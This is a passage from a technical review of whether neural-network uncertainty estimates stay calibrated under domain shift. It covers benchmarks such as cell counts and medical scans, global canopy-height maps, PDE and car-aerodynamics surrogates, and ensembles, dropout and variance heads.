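| Dataset | Number to predict | Training images | Test images | Coverage of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | Cells in a synthetic microscope image | 1 to 200 cells | The same | Close to 90% |
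| Cells-Tails | The same | 50 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells | About 59% for the Gaussian ensemble |
| Cells-Gap | The same | 1 to 50 and 150 to 200 cells | 1 to 200 cells | Slightly better than Cells-Tails |
| ChairAngle | Angle of a synthetic chair | 0 to 90 degrees | The same | Close to 90% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | The same | 15 to 75 degrees | 0 to 90 degrees | Far below 90% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | The same | 0 to 30 and 60 to 90 degrees | 0 to 90 degrees | Far below 90% |
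| AssetWealth | Wealth index of a region, from satellite images | Some African countries | Other African countries | 82% to 89% |
| VentricularVolume | Volume of the heart's left ventricle | End of a contraction | Just before a contraction | 60% to 80% |
| BrainTumourPixels | Tumour pixels in an MRI slice | Random selection of scans | The other scans | 82% to 89% |
| SkinLesionPixels | Lesion pixels in a skin photograph | Austria | Australia | At most about 82% |
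| HistologyNucleiPixels | Pixels of cell nuclei in stained tissue | Two collections | A third, with different preparation and staining | 55% to 70% for most methods |
| AerialBuildingPixels | Building pixels in an aerial photograph | Two dense American cities | A more rural European area | At most about 81% |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real datasets. The shortfall was smallest for the new African countries and for the brain scans, where a random split leaves little domain shift, but it was large for the histology images. If errors are Gaussian and every interval is too narrow by the same factor, coverage of 55% to 70% means errors were about 1.6 to 2.2 times as large as the intervals implied.

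Gustafsson and colleagues also made three datasets between Cells and Cells-Tails, with training ranges that miss progressively more of the test range. Coverage fell at each step, so even a moderate shift reduced it.

Ensembles did best overall on the real datasets, but on histology images conformal prediction clearly had the best coverage. Its intervals have the same width for every image, so the methods that adjusted the width to each image did worse than one that did not. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this. The predicted widths may have shrunk on the new slides, but the published widths are for source images only, so one cannot calculate a growth ratio or tell whether the intervals widened at all. The results show only that the intervals did not keep up with the errors.

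### Refusing to answer on unfamiliar images

Low coverage would matter less if a filter could remove the images on which the intervals fail. The five abstention methods score each image and give no prediction if the score is above a threshold. Gustafsson and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5% of familiar images.

The simplest score is the predicted variance or, for an ensemble, the disagreement. The alternatives compare the image's features, the 512 numbers that the network computes before its final layers, with those of the training images, without using the prediction. The feature-density score comes from a mixture of four Gaussian distributions fitted to the training images' features, and the filter rejects images whose features are improbable under that mixture. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the ten most similar training images.

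On Cells-Tails, feature density raised the coverage of the single network with a variance head from about 54% to 89%. The nearest-neighbour score helped somewhat less, and rejecting images by their predicted variance hardly helped. For the ensembles, feature density also worked better than disagreement in most cases.

The improvement was small on real images. The filter rejected 29% of the heart images, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. The last row of this table follows from the other three.

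| | Cells-Tails | Heart images |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with a prediction | 54% | 71% |
| Coverage on all images | 54% | 73% |
| Coverage on images with a prediction | 89% | 75% |
| Coverage on rejected images | About 13% | About 68% |

On Cells-Tails, the intervals failed on nearly all the rejected images. On the heart images, the intervals were almost as good on the rejected images as on the rest. The score correctly identified those rejected images as unusual, but their errors were not much larger.

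The design of the two datasets may explain part of this. About half of the cell counts from 1 to 200 lie within the training range, so a good filter can keep those images and drop the rest. The heart training images all show the ventricle at its smallest, while the test images all show it full, so the filter may have no familiar images to keep. Gustafsson and colleagues do not settle the question, but suggest that real images may need a better model of density.

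### What pixel counts imply for maps

None of the twelve datasets tests a variance map. Four of the targets are pixel counts, which could be found by summing a map, but the networks predict the count directly. Errors in a map can also cancel in the sum. If a network misses 30 tumour pixels and marks 30 healthy pixels as tumour, the count is right although 60 pixels are wrong.

The benchmark is still relevant to maps because its variance heads and ensembles work the same way in dense regression. Calibrating them on source data did not keep them calibrated elsewhere, and predicting every pixel does not remove the causes of that failure. The coverage figures do not apply to maps, however, because an unfamiliar image may contain many familiar pixels, which would raise coverage, while an error that shifts the whole image would lower it. Gustafsson and colleagues also did not measure ranking directly,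 so an uncertainty map from similar networks might still identify the pixels with the largest errors at a new hospital.

### Tree heights on an unseen continent

Global satellite data allow a stricter test, because researchers can leave a whole continent out of the training data. Lang, Kalischek and colleagues (2021) did this in *Global canopy height regression and uncertainty estimation from GEDI LIDAR waveforms*, before they made their global tree-height map. Their ensemble of ten networks with variance heads takes the returning signal of one GEDI laser pulse and predicts a single canopy height, rather than a map, for the spot the pulse hit, which is about 25 metres wide. The reference heights came from aircraft scans of 68,483 of these spots.

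Each regional test used new networks trained only on the other regions. The first row of the table gives the result for random splits of all the data.

| Test data | Root mean square error (m) | Mean error (m) | Mean relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 3.6 | −0.3 | 25.6% |
| Europe | 2.5 | +0.7 | 45.9% |
| Australia | 3.2 | −0.9 | 32.1% |
| Africa | 3.1 | −0.9 | 24.2% |
| Tropics | 3.1 | −0.9 | 24.2% |

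The root mean square error was lower in every unseen region than with random splits. This doesn't show whether leaving out a region raised the error there, because the random splits mix all regions and more than half of the data come from North America. A fair test for Europe would compare the error there between networks trained with and without European data.

The mean error is more informative. With random splits, the ensemble had no considerable bias on any continent. Without training data from Africa or Australia, it underestimated canopy height there by 0.9 metres on average. Disagreement between the ensemble's members cannot reveal this error because they share it.

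The regional results cover only errors, so they don't show whether the predicted uncertainty rose on unseen continents. The evidence on uncertainty comes from the random splits, where calibration was good. Height estimates with a predicted standard deviation of 3.5 metres had a root mean square error of about 3.5 metres. Dropping the most uncertain 10% of estimates cut the overall error from 3.6 to 3.0 metres, and dropping 30% cut it to 2.7. Most of the predicted uncertainty came from the variance heads rather than from disagreement between ensemble members.

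How one filters also matters. A fixed limit on the stated deviation removed almost all tall trees, while a limit on the deviation as a percentage of height removed almost all low vegetation. Lang and colleagues therefore let the limit grow with height and kept a prediction if

σ < τ(μ + 10 m)

where μ is the predicted height, σ is its stated deviation and τ sets how strict the filter is.

Errors in this laser ensemble can pass into the global map, because the map was trained on the ensemble's predicted heights. The aircraft had scanned no sites in South America or East Asia, so the laser heights there are extrapolations. If they are too low, all five of the map's networks learn the same error. Their variance heads cannot account for it either, because they are trained on the differences between the networks' predictions and those same heights.

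### Calibration of the global map by region

Lang and colleagues tested the map itself on a held-out fifth of the Sentinel-2 image tiles, each 100 kilometres wide. This test is milder than leaving out a continent, because the training and test tiles come from the same continents. Calibration still varied between biomes (broad types of vegetation such as tundra or tropical rainforest), and the team suggests recalibrating the uncertainty for the specific region and purpose. Dropping the most uncertain 20% of pixels reduced the root mean square error, as described earlier, and also reduced the average overestimate from 1.3 to 1.0 metres.

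North of the GEDI range, the map's uncertainty is high in Alaska and northwestern Canada, although the vegetation there is fairly short. Lang and colleagues attribute this to local conditions missing from the training data. If so, the high uncertainty is appropriate. But the map also has visible steps between neighbouring tiles at high latitudes, and a significant part of this error is a constant offset across a tile, comparable to a wrong scale in a depth map. In the northern areas with airborne measurements, the predicted heights were 1.6 metres too high on average, compared with 0.2 metres farther south.

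Finland lies entirely north of the GEDI range. When Yadav and colleagues compared the ensemble's height predictions there with airborne laser data, the root mean square error was 5.5 metres, and the predictions explained only 13% of the variation between pixels. By these figures, predicting the average height for every pixel would have given an error of about 5.9 metres.

The stated deviations were nevertheless close to the right size.

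| Distance from the true height | Share of Finnish pixels | Share expected for a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Within one stated deviation | 79% | 68% |
| Within two | 94% | 95% |
| Within three | 96% | 99.7% |

Most intervals were wide enough, although 4% of errors exceeded three predicted standard deviations, compared with an expected 0.3%. This is good evidence that predicted variances can stay roughly the right size in a new place. But a map that predicted the average height at every pixel, with a constant standard deviation of 5.9 metres, could have had similar coverage. Yadav and colleagues did not test whether the ensemble's uncertainty was higher where the Finnish errors were larger, and they leave tests of their own networks under domain shift to future work.

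### Poor coverage without a new place

The same map did worse against GEDI heights, which come from the same latitudes as its training data. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (Schrödter, Pauls and Gieseke, 2026) compared the map with about 49,000 such heights from 2020. Its 90% intervals covered only 64% of them, and its 50% intervals covered 37%. The average interval width implies a predicted deviation of about 4 metres, but the root mean square error was 6.2 metres.

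A move to new latitudes cannot explain this shortfall. The Gaussian loss is probably not the cause either, because a variance head on Schrödter and colleagues' own network gave 90% intervals that covered 93% to 94% of the heights. However, that network had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of reference heights used in the test. If the two groups converted laser pulses into heights differently, part of the map's apparent error comes from the reference data.

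The map's uncertainty also mostly followed its predicted height, with a correlation of 0.85. Since errors grow with height, the uncertainty can separate tall forest from grassland, but it is less useful for finding the pixels with large errors within a forest. In one example from Schrödter and colleagues, their own network's uncertainty rises at forest edges and the map's does not. Edges are difficult because a small error in the position of a laser pulse can move it from a tree to open ground. Their network's 80% intervals were wider at edges but still covered only 70% of heights there, compared with 78% elsewhere.

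They also found that whether the network appeared well calibrated depended on how they grouped the test data. Among trees taller than 30 metres, fewer than 70% were below the network's predicted 95th percentile. When they grouped pixels by predicted height instead, every group was well calibrated. The results differ because selecting trees that turned out to be tall also selects for trees whose height the network underestimated. Someone using the map knows only the predicted heights, so they cannot correct for this.

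### Is another part of Bavaria a new domain?

Bader, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Evidential Regression for Sparse Forest Height Estimation from Multimodal Satellite Imagery*, tried to obtain both kinds of uncertainty from one network. Their method, evidential regression, replaces the mean and variance at each pixel with four outputs, γ, ν, α and β. The predicted height is γ, and the two uncertainties are

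aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, which represents the amount of evidence for the predicted height. If the aleatoric variance is 25 square metres and ν is 5, the epistemic variance is 5 square metres and the total standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5 metres. The method needs only one network and one forward pass. But the network learns to predict ν from source data, just as a variance head learns to predict variance, so ν is not guaranteed to fall on unfamiliar images.

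On the test set, the intervals' actual coverage differed from the intended coverage by an average of only 2.5 percentage points. However, the test set involves little domain shift. Its areas do not overlap with the training areas, so neighbouring pixels cannot appear in both sets, but all the areas are in Bavaria, and the satellites and tree inventory are the same. Forests may differ somewhat between parts of Bavaria, but much less than between Bavaria and Finland. The result therefore shows good calibration at new locations within a familiar domain.

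It also does not establish that errors are larger where uncertainty is higher. Bader and colleagues compared uncertainty and error separately with the variation in tree height within each pixel. After averaging over image patches, they found that this variation had a correlation of 0.74 with the epistemic variance and 0.58 with the error. With those two correlations, the correlation between epistemic variance and error could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.98. For individual pixels, they found no meaningful relationship with the variation in tree height.

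A more serious shift occurs within the Bavarian images. The inventory lists only trees, so the network never trained on treeless pixels and sometimes predicts trees on open land. The test scores exclude these pixels because they have no reference value.

Other recent forest studies have the same limitation. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, mapped forest biomass in five regions, from Maine to the Colombian lowlands. They found poor calibration in the tree-based methods that most such maps use, including random forests, whose uncertainty is the disagreement between decision trees. They removed training tiles next to the test tiles, but the rest still came from the same regions as the test tiles. Their own method also uses nearby GEDI measurements to make predictions, so it is better suited to filling gaps between measurements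 than to mapping places without any.

*Sub-Meter Canopy Height Synthesis from Sentinel-2 via Anchored Residual Flow* (2026) compares uncertainty with error at each pixel. Its network starts from random noise, so repeated runs give different height maps, and the spread of eight runs serves as the uncertainty. On 50 test tiles, the Spearman correlation between this spread and absolute error was 0.41, but only 65.7% of errors fell within two predicted standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%. If the errors are Gaussian, the predicted standard deviations were about half as large as they should have been. The correlation pools tiles from different forest types, and the spread was larger where trees were tall, so part of the 0.41 reflects differences between forests. The test did not use a separate new site.

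### Scans from other hospitals

The closest medical counterpart is a study of CT scans by Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis*. Doctors often inject a contrast agent to make blood vessels visible in a scan. The researchers used a network to predict, pixel by pixel, how a scan taken without the agent would look with it. They trained the network on patients from Oxford and tested it on 61 patients from hospitals in Poland, Britain, Greece, Brazil and Belgium. They produced uncertainty maps with six methods, including an ensemble and dropout.

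Uncertainty remained informative on the external scans and could still identify images in which the prediction had failed. Dropout was among the best methods for pixels, small regions and whole images. The uncertainty was good at finding severe failures but poor at distinguishing between high-quality images. One method produced separate "aleatoric" and "epistemic" maps, but their rank correlation averaged 0.96 and they performed about equally well.

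The study measured error in the outline of the channel through which blood flows in the aorta, the body's largest artery, although its uncertainty maps describe pixel brightness. The same network predicts this outline, and a pixel counts as wrong if the prediction puts it on the wrong side. The results therefore concern ranking and detection, and do not show whether the predicted deviations in brightness are the right size.

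The external test may also have been easier than ordinary use. Ou and colleagues had no expert outlines for those hospitals, so they used outlines from another network trained on the Oxford data and reviewed them by hand. If both networks make the same mistake and the reviewer misses it, the prediction counts as correct. They also excluded scans they could not align or outline well, which are probably among the hardest.

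Their pixel-level scores cover only the region of the aorta, which is sensible because a strong correlation over a whole scan can hide a weak one in the organ of interest. *When Uncertainty Fails to Localize Error* (2026) cites a prostate MRI study by van Lohuizen and colleagues in which uncertainty correlated much more weakly with error inside the prostate than across the whole slice.

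## Do the signals hold for simulated physical fields outside the training range?

In satellite and medical images, some of the apparent error comes from faulty reference values. Simulated physical fields largely avoid this problem because a numerical solver computes the reference value at every location. A network trained to approximate a solver, like the ones for the car bodies, is called a neural surrogate. A neural operator is a surrogate that learns to solve a family of equations that differ in a coefficient or starting state.

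Surrogates are useful because solvers are slow. Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) report in *DrivAerStar* that simulating 12,000 cars took 1.08 million core-hours, or about 90 per car.

A solver also gives the same field every time it runs on the same input. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats uncertainty about the network as the dominant kind. Researchers can set the domain shift exactly, for instance by raising one coefficient past the end of its training range. The equation stays the same, so this is a covariate shift.

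The reference values are exact only relative to the solver. The car simulations model the average effect of turbulence instead of computing its fluctuations, and Qiu and colleagues found a mean difference of 1.04% from wind-tunnel measurements. Song and colleagues note that solvers also introduce numerical errors by dividing space into cells and stopping after a limited number of steps. Ensemble disagreement includes none of these errors.

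### Heat equations outside the training range

The most favourable results for ensembles come from Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*. Their simplest problem was the heat equation,

∂u/∂t = k ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the temperature at position x and time t, and the diffusivity k sets how fast heat spreads. The temperature starts as a sine wave and stays at zero at both ends. The exact solution is then e^(−kt) sin x, so the wave keeps its shape and fades faster when k is larger. The networks learned from 400 solutions with k between 1 and 5, and the hardest test used values between 7 and 8.

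The ensemble had ten members without variance heads. Mouli and colleagues compared it with a single network with a variance head, with ten dropout passes, and with a Bayesian method that varies only the weights of the last layer. They measured how well uncertainty matched error with n-MeRCI, the normalised mean rescaled confidence interval, which Moukari, Simon and colleagues (2019), in *n-MeRCI*, introduced for depth maps:

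n-MeRCI = (τσ̄ − MAE) / (E₉₅ − MAE)

Here σ̄ is the average stated deviation, MAE is the mean absolute error and E₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the absolute errors. The factor τ is the 95th percentile of |eᵢ|/σᵢ. Multiplying every stated deviation by τ makes it at least as large as the absolute error at 95% of locations. The score measures how much larger than necessary these rescaled deviations are. It is 0 if the deviations are proportional to the absolute errors and 1 if the deviation is the same everywhere, so a score above 1 is worse than having no uncertainty map.

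The four pixels from the earlier example had errors of 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres and stated deviations of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 metres. With so few pixels, the largest values can replace the 95th percentiles. The largest ratio of error to deviation is 13.3, and scaling the deviations by it raises their average from 0.25 to 3.33 metres. The n-MeRCI score is (3.33 − 2.5)/(4 − 2.5) = 0.56, although the same pixels had an AUSE of only 0.033. The n-MeRCI score is much worse because it requires the deviations to be proportional to the errors, while AUSE requires only the right order.

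Because τ is computed from the test errors, n-MeRCI doesn't measure whether the stated deviations are the right size. It also ignores how badly the uncertainty underestimates the error at the worst 5% of locations. Mouli and colleagues write the formula with the largest error instead of E₉₅. If they computed it that way, a constant uncertainty would score below 1 whenever a few errors are exceptionally large.

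The table gives averages over five repetitions. The first column of results is the square root of the ensemble's mean squared error.

| Diffusivity k | Ensemble error | n-MeRCI, ensemble | n-MeRCI, variance head | n-MeRCI, dropout | n-MeRCI, last-layer Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (training range) | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.0015 | 0.02 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
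| 6 to 7 | 0.0049 | 0.03 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.0105 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

All four methods did well in the training range, but only the ensemble did well outside it. The others failed as soon as k passed 5, where the ensemble's error was still tiny compared with the starting wave's height of 1.

Mouli and colleagues looked inside the ensemble to see why. Its members had learned different weights; for instance, one relied mainly on the slowly varying components of its input, while another used all of them. Their internal signals therefore differed for every input. For k between 1 and 5, the training range, each network's last layer turned these signals into nearly the same correct curve. The last layer had not been trained to do this for larger k, so the differences remained in the output. The other methods explore small variations around one trained network, which produce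 similar predictions.

The heat equation may also be unusually well suited to n-MeRCI. If the members mainly get wrong how much the wave has faded, each predicts a sine wave of slightly the wrong height. At any given time, the error and the disagreement are then both largest at the wave's peaks and zero where it crosses zero. One is a fixed multiple of the other, so n-MeRCI is 0 even if the members share most of their error.

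The ensemble's calibration error, which averages the gap between intended and actual coverage over many confidence levels, rose from 0.13 in the training range to 0.37 for k between 7 and 8, but this doesn't necessarily mean that disagreement was too small. An uncertainty exactly equal to the error at every point has a perfect n-MeRCI of 0, yet its intervals cover no points at confidence levels below 68% and all points at levels above it. Systematic errors of this kind produce a high calibration error whatever the size of the disagreement.

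The negative log-likelihood is more informative here because it rises steeply when errors are many times the predicted standard deviation. For k between 7 and 8, it reached about 9 million for the variance head but stayed below zero for the ensemble. The ensemble's error had grown about 25-fold, so its disagreement must also have grown severalfold to keep this value below zero. The paper does not give the average disagreement, so the growth ratio cannot be calculated.

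### Harder equations

Mouli and colleagues repeated the test on other equations. Two of them, the Stefan problem and the advection equation, have solutions with a sharp moving front. The porous medium and Darcy equations describe fluid flowing through materials such as soil. The table compares the training range with the largest shift for each equation.

| Equation | Training range | Test range | n-MeRCI, ensemble, training range | n-MeRCI, ensemble, test range | n-MeRCI, other three methods, test range |
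|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | k from 1 to 5 | 7 to 8 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.80 to 1.70 |
| Porous medium | Exponent from 2 to 3 | 5 to 6 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.69 to 1.52 |
| Darcy flow (2D) | Permeability from 3 to 4 | 5 to 6 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Stefan | Front value from 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| Advection | Speed from 1 to 2 | 3 to 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 to 0.75 |

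The ensemble did clearly better than the other methods on the first three equations. On advection at the largest shift, the variance head had a slightly lower average score (0.38), although it varied a lot between repetitions. The ensemble's scores were worst on the two equations with sharp fronts, but they were just as bad in the training range, so the fronts seem to be the cause rather than the shift. A small mistake in the position of a front produces a large error in a narrow strip, and the ensemble's disagreement has to be in the same strip to match it.

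In the same paper, correcting predictions with a misleading variance map made them worse. The total amount of heat or fluid is often known in advance, so Mouli and colleagues adjusted the predictions to match it, changing them most where the variance was highest. With a variance head on the porous medium equation, this increased the mean squared error by 1,300% even at the smallest shift. On the Stefan problem, the last-layer Bayesian method had high variance where its prediction was already accurate and low variance at the actual error, so the adjustment changed the wrong part of the curve. DiverseNO, the paper's own alternative to an ensemble, is a single network with ten deliberately varied output heads, and it generally scored about as well as the ensemble.

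### Cars with an unfamiliar rear

Tangsali and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks on a much more complicated problem. They trained the networks on 3,252 fastbacks from DrivAerStar and tested them on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estate cars (which have a steep rear). They used another 100 fastbacks to calibrate the disagreement, with one scaling factor for pressure and one for each of the three components of friction.

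| Ensemble of five | Fastbacks (familiar) | Notchbacks | Estate cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation within a car | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| z-RMS before calibration | 3.05 | 3.22 | 3.24 |
| z-RMS after calibration | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals after calibration | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Pressure error relative to fastbacks | 1 | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| Pressure disagreement relative to fastbacks | 1 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
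| Growth ratio | – | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| AUROC for telling the cars from fastbacks | – | 0.56 | 0.88 |

Ensemble disagreement ranked the errors within a car as well on the new body styles as on the familiar one. In the estate car that Tangsali and colleagues show as an example, the largest errors are around the rear edge of the roof and the adjacent pillars, where disagreement is also high.

Before calibration, errors were about three times the disagreement even on familiar cars, partly because the ensemble has only five members. If the truth behaved like one more Gaussian member, the ratio of error to disagreement would follow a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, widened by √1.2. Its z-RMS would be √(2 × 1.2), or 1.55, because some points have a very small disagreement by chance. The remaining factor of about two must come from error that the members share, because the solver's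 pressures contain no noise. By the formulas for shared and individual error, shared error makes up roughly 95% of the ensemble's squared error.

Calibration corrected the size of the ensemble's disagreement on familiar cars, and the correction held up well on the other body styles. On estate cars, z-RMS was only 1.06 even though pressure disagreement had clearly grown less than pressure error, because z-RMS averages over pressure and three components of friction. The ensemble's relative error on estate cars was 35% higher than on fastbacks for pressure but only 5% to 13% higher for friction. The average z-RMS is therefore unreliable for an engineer interested mainly in pressure.

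Disagreement hardly distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks, but the low AUROC is not very worrying because pressure error was only 4% higher on notchbacks. On estate cars, error was 35% higher, and disagreement identified them fairly well.

Tangsali and colleagues compared the ensemble with dropout and with a method based on Gaussian processes. That method sums two variances. The first rises as a point's internal features move away from those of the training data, and the second is a learned residual variance that works much like a variance head.

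| Method | Spearman, estate cars | z-RMS before calibration, fastbacks | z-RMS after calibration, estate cars | Growth ratio, estate cars | AUROC, estate cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.56 | 3.05 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Dropout | 0.57 | 4.27 | 1.13 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Gaussian process, total | 0.71 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

The Gaussian process method ranked errors best, and its uncertainty estimates were closest to the right size before calibration. Most of this came from the residual variance, since the distance-based part had a standard deviation only about a tenth as large as the total. But after calibration on fastbacks, it had the worst z-RMS on estate cars. This fits the theory of variance heads, which have no errors from the new domain to learn from.

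The ensemble had the lowest growth ratio because its pressure error grew the most, by 35%, compared with 18% for dropout. Its disagreement also rose the most, by 11%, while the other two methods' uncertainty rose by 3% to 4%.

Song and colleagues tested dropout, but not an ensemble, on 100 unseen shapes from another collection of simulated cars. Dropout throughout the network gave intervals that covered all the predicted quantities at only 78% of points, even after calibration. Random changes confined to the network's first stage raised coverage to 95% with slightly narrower intervals. Coverage therefore depends on where a method introduces randomness, so a poor result for one version of dropout does not apply to every version.

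### Wing sections at steeper angles

Tangsali and colleagues found a much larger loss of calibration on AirFRANS, a collection of simulated airflows around wing sections. In training, the wing met the air at angles from −2.5 to 12.5 degrees, and the test cases were up to 2.5 degrees beyond either end. They tested only dropout and the Gaussian process method, so these results do not show how an ensemble would have done.

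| | Gaussian process, total | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| z-RMS before calibration, familiar angles | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| z-RMS after calibration, new angles | 4.66 | 2.05 |
| Spearman correlation, new angles | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Growth ratio | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.77 |

At familiar angles, both methods predicted standard deviations of nearly the right size without any correction. At new angles, the deviations were much too small for the errors, although they still ranked the errors well. The growth ratios alone would imply a z-RMS of only about 1.4 and 1.3, so the deviations must have been far too small in some places and only slightly too small in others.

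Dropout's lower z-RMS is not clear evidence of better uncertainty estimates, because its error was already high at familiar angles and grew little at new ones. Its average relative error was 18% at familiar angles, compared with about 8% for the other networks, and 19% at new angles. The Gaussian process method's error rose from 8.5% to 15%.

In one of the wing cases, the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error rose with the number of dropout passes, from 0.57 with five to 0.62 with ten, 0.65 with twenty and 0.66 with forty. The correlation of 0.55 for the five-member ensemble on cars might therefore also rise with more members.

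### Crash simulations

The third dataset of Tangsali and colleagues shows that uncertainty estimates can be low where errors are large, even without an obvious domain shift. It contains 150 simulated car crashes in which the thickness of 33 parts varies by up to 20%. The networks predict how far each of 384,862 points on the structure moves over 125 milliseconds. The final test used only seven crashes, all within the training range of thicknesses, and again there was no ensemble.

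The uncertainty estimates ranked errors less well than they did for airflow. Their Spearman correlation with error was 0.35 for dropout and 0.21 for the Gaussian process method's total uncertainty. The distance-based part of that total had a correlation of −0.10, so it tended to be slightly lower where errors were larger.

Engineers care most about how far certain points are pushed into the passenger compartment. At 185 such points, the calibrated 95% intervals covered 98% of true values with dropout and 93% with the Gaussian process method. These averages hide worse results in the two crashes where the structure sprang back strongly after the impact. The Gaussian process method's error was 3.5 times as large in these two as in the other five, but its uncertainty was the same. Dropout's error was 1.8 times as large, and its uncertainty was 11% lower. Dividing the change in uncertainty by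 the change in error gives about 0.28 for the Gaussian process method and 0.50 for dropout, well below any of the growth ratios for cars or wings. These results show that such failures happen, but seven crashes are too few to tell how often.

### Why the uncertainty of drag did not rank drag errors

Car designers use the pressure field mainly to calculate drag. The drag coefficient is a weighted sum over all the small surface patches i:

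C = κ Σᵢ Aᵢ [(nᵢ·d) pᵢ − fᵢ·d]

Here Aᵢ is the area of the patch, nᵢ is the direction it faces, d is the direction of drag, pᵢ is the pressure and fᵢ is the friction. The constant κ accounts for the car's size and the density and speed of the air.

The ensemble's drag uncertainty was much larger when calculated from each member's complete field than when errors at different points on the surface were assumed to be independent. For dropout, the difference was only about 10%. The ensemble's members evidently differ over large parts of the surface, so their differences add up when drag is summed, while the differences between dropout passes mostly cancel.

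Neither calculation reliably identified the cars with the largest drag errors. One reason Tangsali and colleagues give is that drag errors are what remains after many errors cancel, so a small change in the field can change how the cars rank. Field accuracy and drag accuracy are also only weakly linked in the ensemble. On fastbacks, for example, the ensemble's average prediction had a lower pressure error than its first member alone (20.8% versus 23.1%) but a higher drag error (5.7% versus 4.4%).

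The other reason is bias, which can leave the more uncertain prediction with the smaller error. Suppose an ensemble's drag coefficient predictions share a bias of −0.010 across all cars, and each prediction also has its own error. For one car, the uncertainty is 0.006, and an individual error of +0.006 happens to reduce the total error to 0.004. For another, the uncertainty is 0.002, and an individual error of −0.002 increases the total error to 0.012.

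Repeated training runs of the other two methods support this explanation. Tangsali and colleagues trained each method three times, and the runs ranked the estate cars by predicted drag almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. The correlation with the true drag from the solver was only 0.86 to 0.92, so the runs must share some of their error.

Researchers can avoid these sums by fitting intervals directly to drag errors on held-out cars. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) fits intervals this way for both drag and the surface fields, but warns that coverage may fail for cars unlike the held-out ones.

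### Why the heat and car results look so different

The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they measured different things. Mouli and colleagues used n-MeRCI, a score that ignores the size of the uncertainty, and the ensemble scored as well outside the training range as inside it. The within-car ranking of Tangsali and colleagues, which also ignores size, held up on estate cars too. The disappointing result for cars was that disagreement grew less than error, a shortfall that n-MeRCI cannot detect. The streamflow ensemble of Gallant and Wilson also did well on ranking but badly on size.

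How well disagreement tracks error also depends on the problem. In the heat equation, only the diffusivity changes between examples, and 400 examples cover its training range densely. The ensemble's error was almost zero in that range, so nearly all its error at higher diffusivities came from extrapolation, which is where the members differ. Car shapes vary in many ways, and the ensemble already had a relative pressure error of 21% on familiar cars. The members shared most of that error, and changing the body style increased it only moderately.

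The size of the shift is harder to compare, because a diffusivity and a body style have no common scale. Its effect on error can be compared: error rose by a factor of 25 for the heat equation and 1.35 for estate cars. Disagreement still matched the pattern of errors for the heat equation, despite the larger rise. A small change in the input can also have a large effect, since 2.5 degrees was enough to ruin the calibration for wing sections.

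Other recent studies fall between these two. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) trained a five-member ensemble to predict how fast the plasma in a fusion reactor becomes unstable, and applied it to a reactor with a different design. Error rose steadily with disagreement among the members. The intervals widened on the new reactor, but still contained the true value too rarely in the most unfamiliar cases. The pattern is the same as for the estate cars, although the network predicts one number rather than a field.

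Uncertainty can also become worse at ranking errors outside the training range. *Bayesian Kolmogorov-Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures* (2026) used a Bayesian neural network to predict the effects of turbulence on airflow and tested it on a flow geometry left out of training. Uncertainty about the network's weights rose where the new flow differed most from the training flows, but not enough to match the error, and it ranked errors much less well than on familiar flows. Good results for a whole test set can also hide failures on single cases, as *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators* (2026) found after training about 46,000 networks.

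## When does disagreement stay flat or fall while error rises?

In the car and wing tests, uncertainty rose after the shift, but by less than the error. Khan and Šiljak found that when they made a simulated floor slippery, an ensemble's forecast error almost tripled while disagreement among its members fell.

### A world model that forecasts image features

The task was Push-T, a simulation in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. The world model, DINO-WM, has two parts. The first is DINOv2, a pretrained encoder that divides each camera image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, or features. The encoder is frozen, meaning it doesn't change when the world model is trained. The second part is a predictor, which receives the features of three successive frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the pusher's actions. It predicts the features of the next frame.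 Only the images show where the block is and how it is moving.

Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors with the same architecture and measured disagreement by the spread of their predicted features. To measure error, they trained a small extra network (a probe) to estimate the block's position from features. The error is the distance in pixels between the estimated and true positions. The image is 512 pixels wide, and the block is 120 pixels across.

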